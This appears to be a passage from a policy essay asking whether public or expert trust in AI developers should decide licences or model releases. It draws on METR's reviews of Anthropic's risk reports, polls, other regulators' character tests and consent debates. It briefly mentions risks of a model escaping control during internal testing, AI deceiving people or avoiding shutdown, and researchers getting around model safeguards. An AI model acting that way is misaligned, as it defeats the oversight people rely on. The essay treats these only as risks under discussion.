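Outside reviewers can use much better evidence to investigate a narrower question, such as whether a developer's risk report supports its conclusions. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published a review in May of what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

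Two later reviews dealt with Anthropic's August risk report. Most people would count both as independent, but they were done on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't remove anything. For the second review, on AI's role in research, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

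Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version, but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and judged that the public report had understated the speed-up. In November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

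On that indicator Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So a well-informed person might trust Anthropic's conclusion about the danger but be more careful with its public wording, a distinction that a poll with one question about trusting Anthropic couldn't record.

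METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check that evidence for themselves. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, which is a safeguard, but the public must still trust METR to have interpreted the hidden evidence fairly. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this work again.

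It is also hard to say how the episode should affect trust in Anthropic. Anthropic's understatement is a reason to trust its reports less, but the company also gave outsiders the access that exposed it, which is a reason to trust Anthropic more than a company that lets no one in. If the public punishes the understatement without giving credit for the access, other developers will learn to keep reviewers out.

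### Whether the public ranks developers as the experts do

Five companies appear both in the safety index and in Morning Consult's polling on AI brands, with Gemini standing for Google.

| Company | Place in the index, out of nine | Trust, everyone | Trust, those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 17% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 32% | 58% |
| Google | 3rd | 38% | 72% |
| Meta | 4th | 38% | 56% |
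| DeepSeek | 8th | 16% | 50% |

A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between the index and trust among all respondents is about 0.05, so the two orders are practically unrelated. Leaving out people with no opinion raises it to 0.7. Nearly all of the difference comes from Anthropic, which most Americans can't rate.

The 0.7 correlation is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only five companies, a random order would match the index at least that well about 12% of the time. Some people may also have been rating products rather than companies.

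More importantly, the public could rank developers correctly for reasons unrelated to safety, and its trust would then be unwarranted even though it agreed with the experts. Meta and DeepSeek are at the bottom of both lists. The index's reviewers faulted DeepSeek for publishing no safety framework, whereas an American might distrust it simply because it is Chinese, and might distrust Meta because of Facebook's record on privacy. If DeepSeek published an excellent framework, that American's opinion of it would probably stay the same.

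Trust ratings of company leaders agree with the index even less. TechSpot reported that young adults in the CNBC poll trusted Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg slightly more than Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei. Matching each man to his company gives a rank correlation with the index of −0.4. Many respondents may not have known who Pichai and Amodei were, so this doesn't prove that young people prefer careless developers. But a regulator who used the poll to choose between Anthropic and xAI would have picked xAI, which failed on the index.

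Changes over time would be a better test than any single ranking, because a company's nationality and fame change little from year to year. Between the two most recent editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral was new to the list but came last, so its arrival can't explain xAI's fall. A pollster who asked the same people about both companies before and after could check whether trust in Meta rose relative to trust in xAI. If that happened only among Democrats, Musk's politics would be a more likely explanation than xAI's safety record.

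## Trust as a test for a licence

Trust is at best a weak sign of how a developer behaves, but an official deciding who may build advanced AI might still want every sign available. Under a licensing system, a company would need a licence before it could train or sell advanced models, and a regulator could refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or take it away. To grant one, the regulator would have to predict how the company would behave with models that don't exist yet.

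### The proposals of 2026

In 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build advanced general-purpose AI. Few of the proposals under discussion in 2026 would require a licence. Most would impose duties on the largest developers and let the government stop a dangerous model, without anyone having to judge whether the company is fit to build AI.

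In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five elements for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and controls on the overall pace of development. The government could block training that it considered too risky. This comes close to a licence, since a company would need official consent to train its next model and couldn't compete for long without it. But consent wouldn't certify that the company was trustworthy. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says companies should remain liable for careless harm even if they comply with the legislation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*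 that US legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January.

Anthropic has also published a more detailed framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. It would cover only models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and only if their developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic later showed members of Congress a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

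Members of Congress have their own versions. In July, two Republican representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act with some Democratic support. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

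The executive branch may already be running something like a licensing system. In June an executive order from President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, but that in the same month the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the administration's newer, unpublished framework a de facto licensing system.

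California, New York and Illinois have enacted lighter rules that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic describes California's law as applying the principle "trust but verify", but the law does this through disclosure requirements and does not require anyone to measure trust.

As published or reported, the rules in these laws and proposals depend on computing power, revenue, test results or the size of a possible disaster, not on how much the public or experts trust a developer. The only possible exception is the administration's framework, which is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether officials' opinion of a company affects what the company may release.

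### The argument for counting trust

Someone who wanted to add trust to a licensing test could argue like this:

1. A licence should go only to developers that are fit to hold it.
2. Fitness includes motives and habits, which are hard to inspect.
3. Trust is evidence of those motives and habits.
4. Trust tells a regulator something that audits and records don't.
5. So trust should count in the decision.

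The case for requiring fitness is that penalties come too late. Anthropic's framework would tie fines to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeat violations, which should deter ordinary carelessness. But fines can't fully deter a risk that would bankrupt the company anyway, and the higher fines would apply only after a repeat violation, when a second catastrophe may already have happened. Inspecting each model before release, regardless of the company's character, would miss earlier failures, such as the theft of a model or a model escaping control during an internal test. Because a regulator can't watch everything, it has to consider who is in charge of the work it doesn't see, so I think the case for requiring fitness holds for the most dangerous work.

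Motives are hard to inspect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Someone sincerely worried about AI could have written the same essay as a market leader hoping to hold back its rivals. Habits are easier to inspect because they leave traces. If managers keep shortening safety tests to meet release dates, inspectors can find the pattern by comparing those dates with the test logs, and an embedded evaluator might witness it directly. So the premise is true of motives but only partly true of habits, and it becomes weaker as inspectors get better access.

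The best argument for treating trust as evidence is that it can combine information that no official has collected. Customers, former employees and journalists each know something about a company, and its reputation may reflect all of it. Trust can be an imperfect guide and still be useful, as long as it is lower, on average, for unfit developers.

How much a regulator learns depends on how much lower. Suppose one developer in five is unfit, and that low trust scores go to 60% of unfit developers and 40% of fit ones. The chance that a developer with a low score is unfit is then

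(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%.

A low score raises the probability that a developer is unfit from 20% to 27%, but a regulator that refused every developer with a low score would still be wrong nearly three times out of four. The actual difference in scores between fit and unfit developers could easily be smaller than in this example, because so much of the public's trust depends on party and familiarity.

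Trust also has to add to what the regulator already knows. Most people learn about developers from news reports, which the regulator can read too. If an audit finds a hidden flaw and trust falls ten points after newspapers report it, a regulator that counts both the audit and the poll has counted one flaw twice. Trust adds information only if it would differ between two developers with identical audits and records. That could happen if many people had noticed problems that officials never heard about. In that case a complaints line would be more useful than a poll, because a complaint can include a date and a description of what went wrong.

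The conclusion also assumes something the list leaves out, which is that using the evidence wouldn't make it unreliable. With billions at stake, a developer whose licence depended on a poll would have a strong incentive to manipulate it, whereas a patient being weighed by a doctor usually has no reason to tamper with the scales.

### How other regulators judge character

Regulators in other industries already judge people's motives and habits, usually without measuring their popularity. Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, a person can take a senior job at a bank only if they pass a fit-and-proper test, in which regulators check their honesty, competence and record.

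The Financial Conduct Authority's version has three headings: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The matters listed under the first heading mostly concern a person's past conduct rather than public opinion of them. They include criminal convictions, adverse findings by a court, dismissal from a position of trust, and a lack of candour with regulators. If the authority intends to refuse an applicant, it must give written reasons and allow at least 14 days for a reply. The applicant can then take the case to a tribunal.

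US broadcasting law has an older and vaguer test. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the Federal Communications Commission consider an applicant's "character", and the commission spent decades deciding what that meant. A 1986 policy statement narrowed it mainly to misconduct that bears on whether a broadcaster will obey the rules and tell the commission the truth. In 1981, an appeals court had already upheld the loss of RKO General's Boston television licence because the company had not been candid with the commission.

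A similar rule for AI would have to deal with cases like Anthropic's public risk report in August, which METR judged to have understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Under a candour rule, officials would examine what Anthropic told the regulator and whether it left out anything important. They could do this from documents, regardless of how many Americans had heard about the case, and Anthropic could defend its wording.

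Nuclear plants come closest to using trust as a test. US rules require a background investigation of anyone who will have unescorted access to the protected parts of a plant, including reference checks on the person's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. Investigators must also contact people the applicant didn't name, and close relatives don't count as referees. Anyone denied access must be told why and given a chance to have the decision reviewed. These checks measure trust, but they draw on people who have worked with the applicant, and an investigator can ask them the reasons for their opinions.

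The restart of Three Mile Island shows how a regulator's test of trust differs from a test of popularity. After one reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the undamaged one closed and spent years examining the operator's management, including cheating by staff on their licensing exams. In 1982, voters in the three surrounding counties opposed a restart by a wide margin in a non-binding referendum. The commission allowed it in 1985. That decision may have been wrong, and the neighbours may have deserved a veto, but either way the commission was answering a different question from the voters.

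### What happens when a score decides a licence

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. A trust score would be highly vulnerable to this. Suppose a developer is four points short of the score it needs for a licence. It can close the gap with $80 million of advertising or $400 million of safety work, which costs more per point because few people hear about it. A company that cared only about the licence would buy the advertising, and shareholders would press a company that also cared about safety to do the same.

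This would make trust even weaker evidence of conduct. If conduct explained half of the variation in trust between firms before licensing, the more trusted of two firms would be the better behaved 75% of the time. If differences in publicity then added three times as much variation as conduct, conduct would explain only a fifth, and the figure would fall to 65%. Even 65% is optimistic, because it assumes that careful and careless firms advertise equally, when careless firms would need more publicity to reach the required level of trust. If each firm bought just enough publicity to reach that level, they would all score about the same, and the score would not distinguish careful firms from careless ones.

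Firms could also gain by attacking each other. If regulators compared applicants, a campaign that lowered a rival's trust score by five points would help a firm as much as one that raised its own by five, and suspicion is probably easier to create than trust.

A trust test for licences might do the most damage to disclosure. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on developers to report incidents and publish what they find. Honest reporting can reduce public trust in a developer, so if losing trust meant losing a licence, developers would be penalised for the openness that those laws are meant to produce.

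A reasonable reply is that developers might compete for trust by behaving better. Amodei describes something like this in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

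Even if the mechanism works as well as Amodei says, a public trust score lacks the features it depends on. Job candidates in this field know a lot about the companies, and they name the practice that persuaded them. A company that learns its score has fallen by three points doesn't know what to fix, and may turn to marketing to raise it.

### Newcomers and the courts

A trust test would put little-known developers at a disadvantage, however well they behaved. If a licence required the trust of 30% of all adults, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta would have qualified on Morning Consult's figures from spring 2026, counting trust in Gemini and Copilot as trust in Google and Microsoft. Anthropic would have failed because most people had no opinion of it, even though it led the Future of Life Institute's safety index that summer.

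Leaving out people with no opinion would help Anthropic but not a real newcomer. If 2% of a 5,000-person sample had heard of a start-up, its score would be based on 100 people and have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Those 100 would also be unrepresentative, probably including customers, investors and people who had confused the start-up with something else.

Exempting small companies reduces the problem, because a start-up could then build a reputation before it needed a licence. Anthropic has urged such an exemption for transparency rules, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers would provide one in part. But under the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, a laboratory that spent $1 billion on research before selling anything to the public would need a licence while hardly anyone knew its name. A fit-and-proper test treats such a company more fairly because the people who run it have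 records that can be judged, even though the company has none.

A refused developer would also have good grounds to sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US courts can strike down arbitrary agency decisions, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court required a rational connection between an agency's findings and its choice. The developer's lawyers would point out that a slightly different questionnaire might have reversed the result. They would add that the developer had no way to rebut a survey result, whereas it could rebut a claim that it skipped a test by showing that it ran the test.

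Congress could weaken this objection by writing the trust test into law, though the test might then face a constitutional objection. A Seattle ordinance allowed a home for poor elderly people in certain areas only if the owners of two thirds of the property within 400 feet agreed. The Supreme Court rejected that condition in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928) because the neighbours could refuse for any reason or none. In 1976, however, the Court let an Ohio city put zoning changes to a referendum, so deciding by popular vote isn't always unlawful. It is uncertain how a court would rule on a poll, but a poll looks more like the Seattle case to me, since a thousand anonymous respondents are not an electorate and don't know that they are deciding anything.

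### Asking experts instead

A regulator could use ratings from experts, who know more than the public and are harder to sway with advertising, but the result could depend on which experts it chose. In Pew's 2024 survey, most experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, but only a minority of those at private companies did. A regulator that refused a licence whenever more than half of its panel lacked confidence would refuse one if the panel were academics with these views, but grant one if the panel came from industry.

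Experts may also be cheaper to influence. Winning over millions of people takes a national campaign, but winning over a panel of 500 researchers would take only some grants, free computing time and workshop invitations, none of which has to be corrupt. The independent evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill raise a similar problem. Developers could pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, but a developer could still choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

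A regulator could deal with both problems by selecting a few experts, checking them for conflicts of interest, giving them access to the company and requiring written reasons. That would be a good system, but it would be an audit, and the experts' level of trust would add very little to their explanation of what they found.

### Trust as a trigger for inspection

A more modest proposal is to use low trust only as a reason to examine a developer more closely. A mistake would then inconvenience the developer rather than put it out of business, so it would have less reason to spend money on raising its score and a weaker case in court.

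Using low trust scores to choose which developers to inspect would find more unfit ones only if the regulator can't inspect every developer. With the made-up figures from earlier, 44% of developers would have low scores, and inspecting them would catch 60% of the unfit ones. Inspecting the same number at random would catch 44%. That improvement would be worthwhile for a regulator with hundreds of firms and few inspectors. But there are only about five frontier laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), so a regulator can inspect them all.

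The best reason to consider a trigger anyway, given in the same document, is that the regulator may be short of staff. The document criticises a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed a deadline, which would make the check only as strong as the agency's capacity. An overstretched agency needs some way to set priorities, but it would have better signals than a poll, such as a late incident report, a sudden departure of safety staff, or a new model far more capable than the last. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and inspectors would know from that report what to look for.

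If a regulator used trust as a trigger despite this, it should look for a fall in one developer's score relative to its rivals' scores. That comparison would partly cancel out the effects of a change of president or a general panic about AI. High trust should also never excuse a developer from inspection, because inspectors would then leave alone a company that had successfully hidden its faults.

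### Asking staff in confidence

Employees are better placed than anyone to know whether a company's practices match its promises. California's law already protects whistleblowers at large developers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. But whistleblowing depends on one person being sure and brave enough to come forward. A confidential survey could pick up doubts that many employees share but none would risk a career to report.

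Banking has a partial precedent. From 2016 the Banking Standards Board, a British membership body, surveyed bank staff each year about their firms' culture, including whether they would worry about the consequences of raising a concern. The Board had no power over licences, which probably helped it get honest answers.

For AI developers, anonymity would be difficult in a safety team of twelve people. One solution is randomised response, a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In a simple version, each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No manager can tell what a "yes" means. But since about half of all employees say "yes" because of the coin, the true share is roughly

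2 × (share answering "yes") − 1.

If 60% answer "yes", the true figure is about 20%. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question: with 400 employees, the margin of error would be almost ten points instead of about four. The method therefore suits large companies better than small ones.

Staff surveys will be gamed if a licence depends on them. Many employees own shares in their company, and refusing it a licence could wipe out their savings, so even a worried engineer might give a favourable answer. An email from managers explaining what was at stake would be enough to influence answers, without any threats. An employee with a grudge would be tempted to give an unfairly negative answer.

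The survey would work better as a source of leads, with questions about events as well as attitudes. Asking whether staff trust their managers to delay an unsafe release is useful because no document records that motive. A more useful question is whether they saw anyone shorten a safety test in the past year, because inspectors can then search the test logs for it. If they find it, the regulator can raise the incident with the company, and the company can respond.

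## Trust as a condition for releasing an AI system

A trust score is weak evidence of how carefully a developer works, so it is a poor test for granting a licence. Public trust might still matter when a developer releases a particular AI system. A surgeon has to respect a patient's refusal of an operation, even if the refusal rests on a mistake and the operation would have gone well. If releasing a risky system requires consent in the same way, the public's attitude matters whether or not it is a good guide to the developer's conduct.

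### The argument from consent

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People exposed to a serious risk should have a say in whether they bear it.
2. A trust survey records what they would say.
3. So when trust in a developer is low, the government should delay its release, or limit it to fewer users or safer uses.

The first premise is plausible, but "a say" has to mean less than a veto. If every person could veto a risk to the public, one person could close every power station. Society has to decide collectively about risks that nobody can escape, and in a democracy elected representatives usually make these decisions. A critic could reply that voters have therefore had their say already. That reply would be stronger if Congress had passed a law on releasing AI systems. Blocking a release also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a patient whose illness the system would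 have detected.

The case for requiring public trust before release depends largely on who bears the risk. People who ask a chatbot for tax advice accept the risk of a wrong answer by asking, and they can stop, so a poll adds nothing to that choice. Collective consent matters when the harm falls on someone else, for example when a criminal uses a new model to attack a hospital's computers.

### Why a trust survey doesn't record consent

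The second premise is much weaker, because people often trust a company without accepting its system, or the reverse. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between people's confidence in organisations to develop and use AI and their acceptance of AI systems, so the two share only 27% of their variation.

People who are asked about AI companies in general may not have the relevant kind of system in mind. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 for the first type of AI they thought of, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Answers about companies in general therefore can't be treated as permission to release a powerful new agent.

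A patient's agreement to surgery counts only if the surgeon has explained the operation, and public agreement to the release of an AI system similarly depends on people understanding what the system can do. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of US adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could assess its ability to avoid being shut down. The institute campaigns on these dangers and decided which answers were accurate, but it is easy to believe that many adults misjudge these abilities.

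When people are poorly informed, their trust can't authorise a release, but their distrust might still be a reason to wait. Similarly, a surgeon can't rely on consent from a patient who misunderstood the procedure, but usually has to respect that patient's refusal. However, many people with low trust haven't refused anything and have only told a pollster that they lack confidence in some companies.

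A national majority may also outvote the people most at risk. Suppose a system threatens the jobs of 5% of the population. If 20% of them accept its release and 60% of everyone else does, national support is

(0.05 × 20) + (0.95 × 60) = 58%.

A system can pass a trust poll of all adults even if four in five of the people it threatens object, because the poll gives their answers the same weight as those of people it doesn't threaten. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 44% of Americans aged 30 to 49 worried about losing work to AI, compared with 8% of those over 65, most of whom did not have jobs.

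Polling only the people exposed to a system is difficult if there are few of them. A group that makes up 1% of adults would account for about 51 people in Pew's sample, and the margin of error for that group would be around 14 points. If a system could cause a worldwide disaster, most of the people exposed live outside the country that holds the poll.

### Social licence in mining and energy

Mining companies have faced a version of this problem for decades. In 1997 Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, popularised the term "social licence" for local people's informal, continuing acceptance of a mine. Roadblocks and strikes can delay a mine for months even when the company holds every legal permit. Unlike a permit, a social licence has no expiry date, and the community can withdraw it at any time.

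In 2003, for example, 81% of voters in Esquel, Argentina, opposed a planned gold mine. The vote wasn't binding, but the province soon banned open-pit metal mining, and the company never built the mine.

The idea has since spread to AI. Martin Whittaker runs Just Capital, a non-profit that ranks companies on how responsibly they behave. In Just Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026), he says its polling should help companies build trust that "earns and maintains long-term social license to operate".

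But social licence differs from trust. In a model of social licence by the consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, a community can accept a mine because it considers the project legitimate, and full trust comes only at a later stage. Requiring trust before release would hold AI developers to a higher standard than many accepted mines have met.

Making acceptance a formal condition can also have drastic effects. From 2015, England's planning rules required a new onshore wind farm to have the backing of the affected community. Developers almost stopped applying, even though about two thirds of the British public supported onshore wind in government surveys. Wind farms would have met a requirement for majority support in a national poll, so the rule's effect depended on whose support it required. The government dropped the local requirement in 2024.

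### Genetically modified crops and nuclear waste

Public acceptance had a much larger effect on genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe than in the United States. Between 1998 and 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops because several governments refused to support any. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the growing of a GM crop without disputing its safety, and more than half have done so. EU scientists still assess the risk, but national politicians decide whether it is acceptable.

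American regulators approved GM crops without measuring public acceptance. In 2018, about half of Americans told Pew that GM foods were worse for health than other foods, but most of the country's maize and soya was already genetically modified. Buyers still had some power. In 2004, for example, Monsanto shelved its GM wheat when many American farmers feared that foreign customers would refuse it.

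Scientific reviews have generally found approved GM foods as safe as conventional ones, so European refusals probably kept out some useful and harmless products. Anyone who argues that releasing a technology requires public consent has to accept such losses, because a right to refuse has to include refusing good proposals.

Finland's choice of a nuclear waste site shows how a government can ask for consent properly. Finland gave the host municipality a veto. The council of Eurajoki, which already had nuclear reactors, voted 20 to 7 in 2000 to accept the repository, and the builders went ahead. The US Congress, by contrast, chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 as the only candidate site for a national repository, against the state's wishes. Nevada objected formally in 2002 and Congress overrode it, but the repository still hasn't opened.

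In 2012, a poll in England found that about two thirds of people in Copeland, a district of Cumbria with a large nuclear site, supported continuing the search for a nuclear waste repository there, as did just over half of people across the county. The county council still rejected the plan the next year and ended the search. It is debatable whether the council or the poll better represented Cumbria, but only the council had the authority to decide, and it had spent years studying the proposal.

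The Finnish councillors agreed to a specific facility at a specific site, and everyone knew beforehand that a refusal would be final. People who answer a trust survey, by contrast, are not judging a specific proposal and don't know that their answers might decide anything.

### A rule that half the public must have some confidence

Suppose a law allows a developer to release an advanced model only if at least half of US adults have at least "some" confidence in the developer, and OpenAI applies to release a model. The regulator has to choose a survey, and the table shows what would happen under several reasonable choices.

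| Survey and question | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: at least "some" confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 33% | Blocked |
| Gallup: "some" or "a lot" of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% | Blocked |
| Gillespie and colleagues: at least "moderate" confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests | Probably above 50% | Allowed |
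| Morning Consult: "some" or "a lot" of trust in OpenAI to do the right thing, all adults | 32% | Blocked |
| Morning Consult: the same question, only people with an opinion | 58% | Allowed |

Pew and Gillespie et al. are both reputable, and both count the middle of a five-point scale as confidence. Yet if release depended on measured trust, OpenAI could be allowed to release its model based on one survey but not the other.

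Only Morning Consult asked about OpenAI. Under any of the other questions, the regulator would have to give every developer the same answer.

Morning Consult's two results come from the same answers and differ only in whether they include the 44% of people with no opinion. Under the consent argument, these people should be included, because people who have never thought about OpenAI haven't agreed to anything. The right figure is therefore 32%. Even Google's Gemini, with 38%, would fail by that standard.

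Congress could write the exact survey question into the law. That would end arguments about which survey to use, but legislators and lobbyists already know roughly what result each wording would produce, so they could choose the wording to get the result they wanted. Chance would still matter near the threshold. If the true figure were 49%, a survey as precise as Pew's would show 50% or more about one time in nine. A developer that commissioned five such surveys and submitted the best one would pass 44% of the time.

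### Polls on slowing or pausing AI

Pollsters can ask people directly whether they accept faster AI development. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully. International Business Times reports that in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.

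The difference between 72% and 55% probably comes partly from the questions. Just Capital's question mentioned more careful evaluation as a benefit and grouped pausing with slowing, which is quite a different policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so the 72% is not good evidence of support for a halt.

Support for slowing down is broad, though. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, while only 8% of all adults said it was developing too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than keeping the United States ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first.

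In Just Capital's survey, 55% of respondents said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, and 51% said it would increase their trust in AI companies. Most of the 55% expected only a small increase, with 38% of all respondents answering "a little" and 17% "a lot". Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the survey used an opt-in sample of 1,000 people on a single day.

Even if the predictions are accurate, a rule that delays a release until trust improves could reward a developer for waiting six months without fixing anything, because waiting alone might raise trust. Among supporters of a pause, 23% named no specific concern they wanted addressed during it.

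Just Capital's results also suggest that wanting a delay is different from distrusting developers. Daily AI users were more likely to support pausing or slowing (78%) than the public as a whole. Yet frequent users generally trust developers more. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 44% of the heaviest users trusted an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on AI regulation, compared with 26% of all adults. A regulator who treated low trust as a wish for delay would expect heavy users to favor fast releases most.

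In Just Capital's survey, daily AI users were more likely than the public to support a pause, but also more likely to call each of five possible downsides of a pause a major problem. Some of this pattern could come from respondents in opt-in surveys who habitually say yes. Alternatively, people who really do use AI daily may have thought more about the subject. A probability panel could help show which explanation is right.

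### Local votes on data centres

*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports how Americans voted on this part of the AI industry on 3 November 2026. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Elsewhere, voters approved five complete bans on data centres, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and some milder limits. Nine of the 40 votes for limits were non-binding.

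The closest case to informed consent was in Janesville, Wisconsin, where voters gave themselves the right to approve or reject development costing more than $450 million on a proposed data centre site. They would vote on a known project after a campaign, and the result would be binding.

The 40 results can't show how the whole country would vote, because residents often organise a ballot measure when a local project has angered them, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. But surveys have found similar views. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

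The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that national opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Opposition rose by a similar amount among the 1,241 people it interviewed both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. The correlation between these people's earlier and later answers was only 0.55, partly because of careless answering and partly because of real changes in opinion. Either way, the result of a vote could depend a great deal on its date.

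People's answers also depend on what they would get in return. In the Washington AI Network survey, 47% opposed data centres and 34% supported them. When respondents considered a package that included lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs and limits on water use, 24% were opposed and 50% in favour. The network announced the results on the day of a gala sponsored by several AI companies, which have an interest in the finding that opposition is "movable". The package was also hypothetical, so nobody had to deliver it. Still, the swing shows how much consent depends on the terms offered, which a trust question leaves out.

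Local votes would work less well for AI models than for data centres. A data centre's noise and water use mostly affect the people nearby, who can vote to block it. A town that voted against a new model would still be exposed to cyberattacks carried out with it. The vote would have to be national or global, and the United States has no procedure for a national referendum. Developers also release models every few months, too often for a vote on each. Voters could more realistically decide on standing rules, such as which kinds of system need approval.

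### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen largely by lottery studies a question, hears from experts and makes recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but its organisers survey participants before and after the discussions to see how their opinions change. Both methods address the problem of uninformed answers.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, however, they were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask the user before completing an action. A regulator could write that requirement into the terms of a release, but could not derive such a requirement from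 a low trust score. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project, but academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance.

Small samples limit what these exercises can show. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273 people who hadn't deliberated. If both were simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points. For the separate Colorado groups, of 52 and 67 people, it would be about 18 points. Measuring how each participant's answers changed would be more precise.

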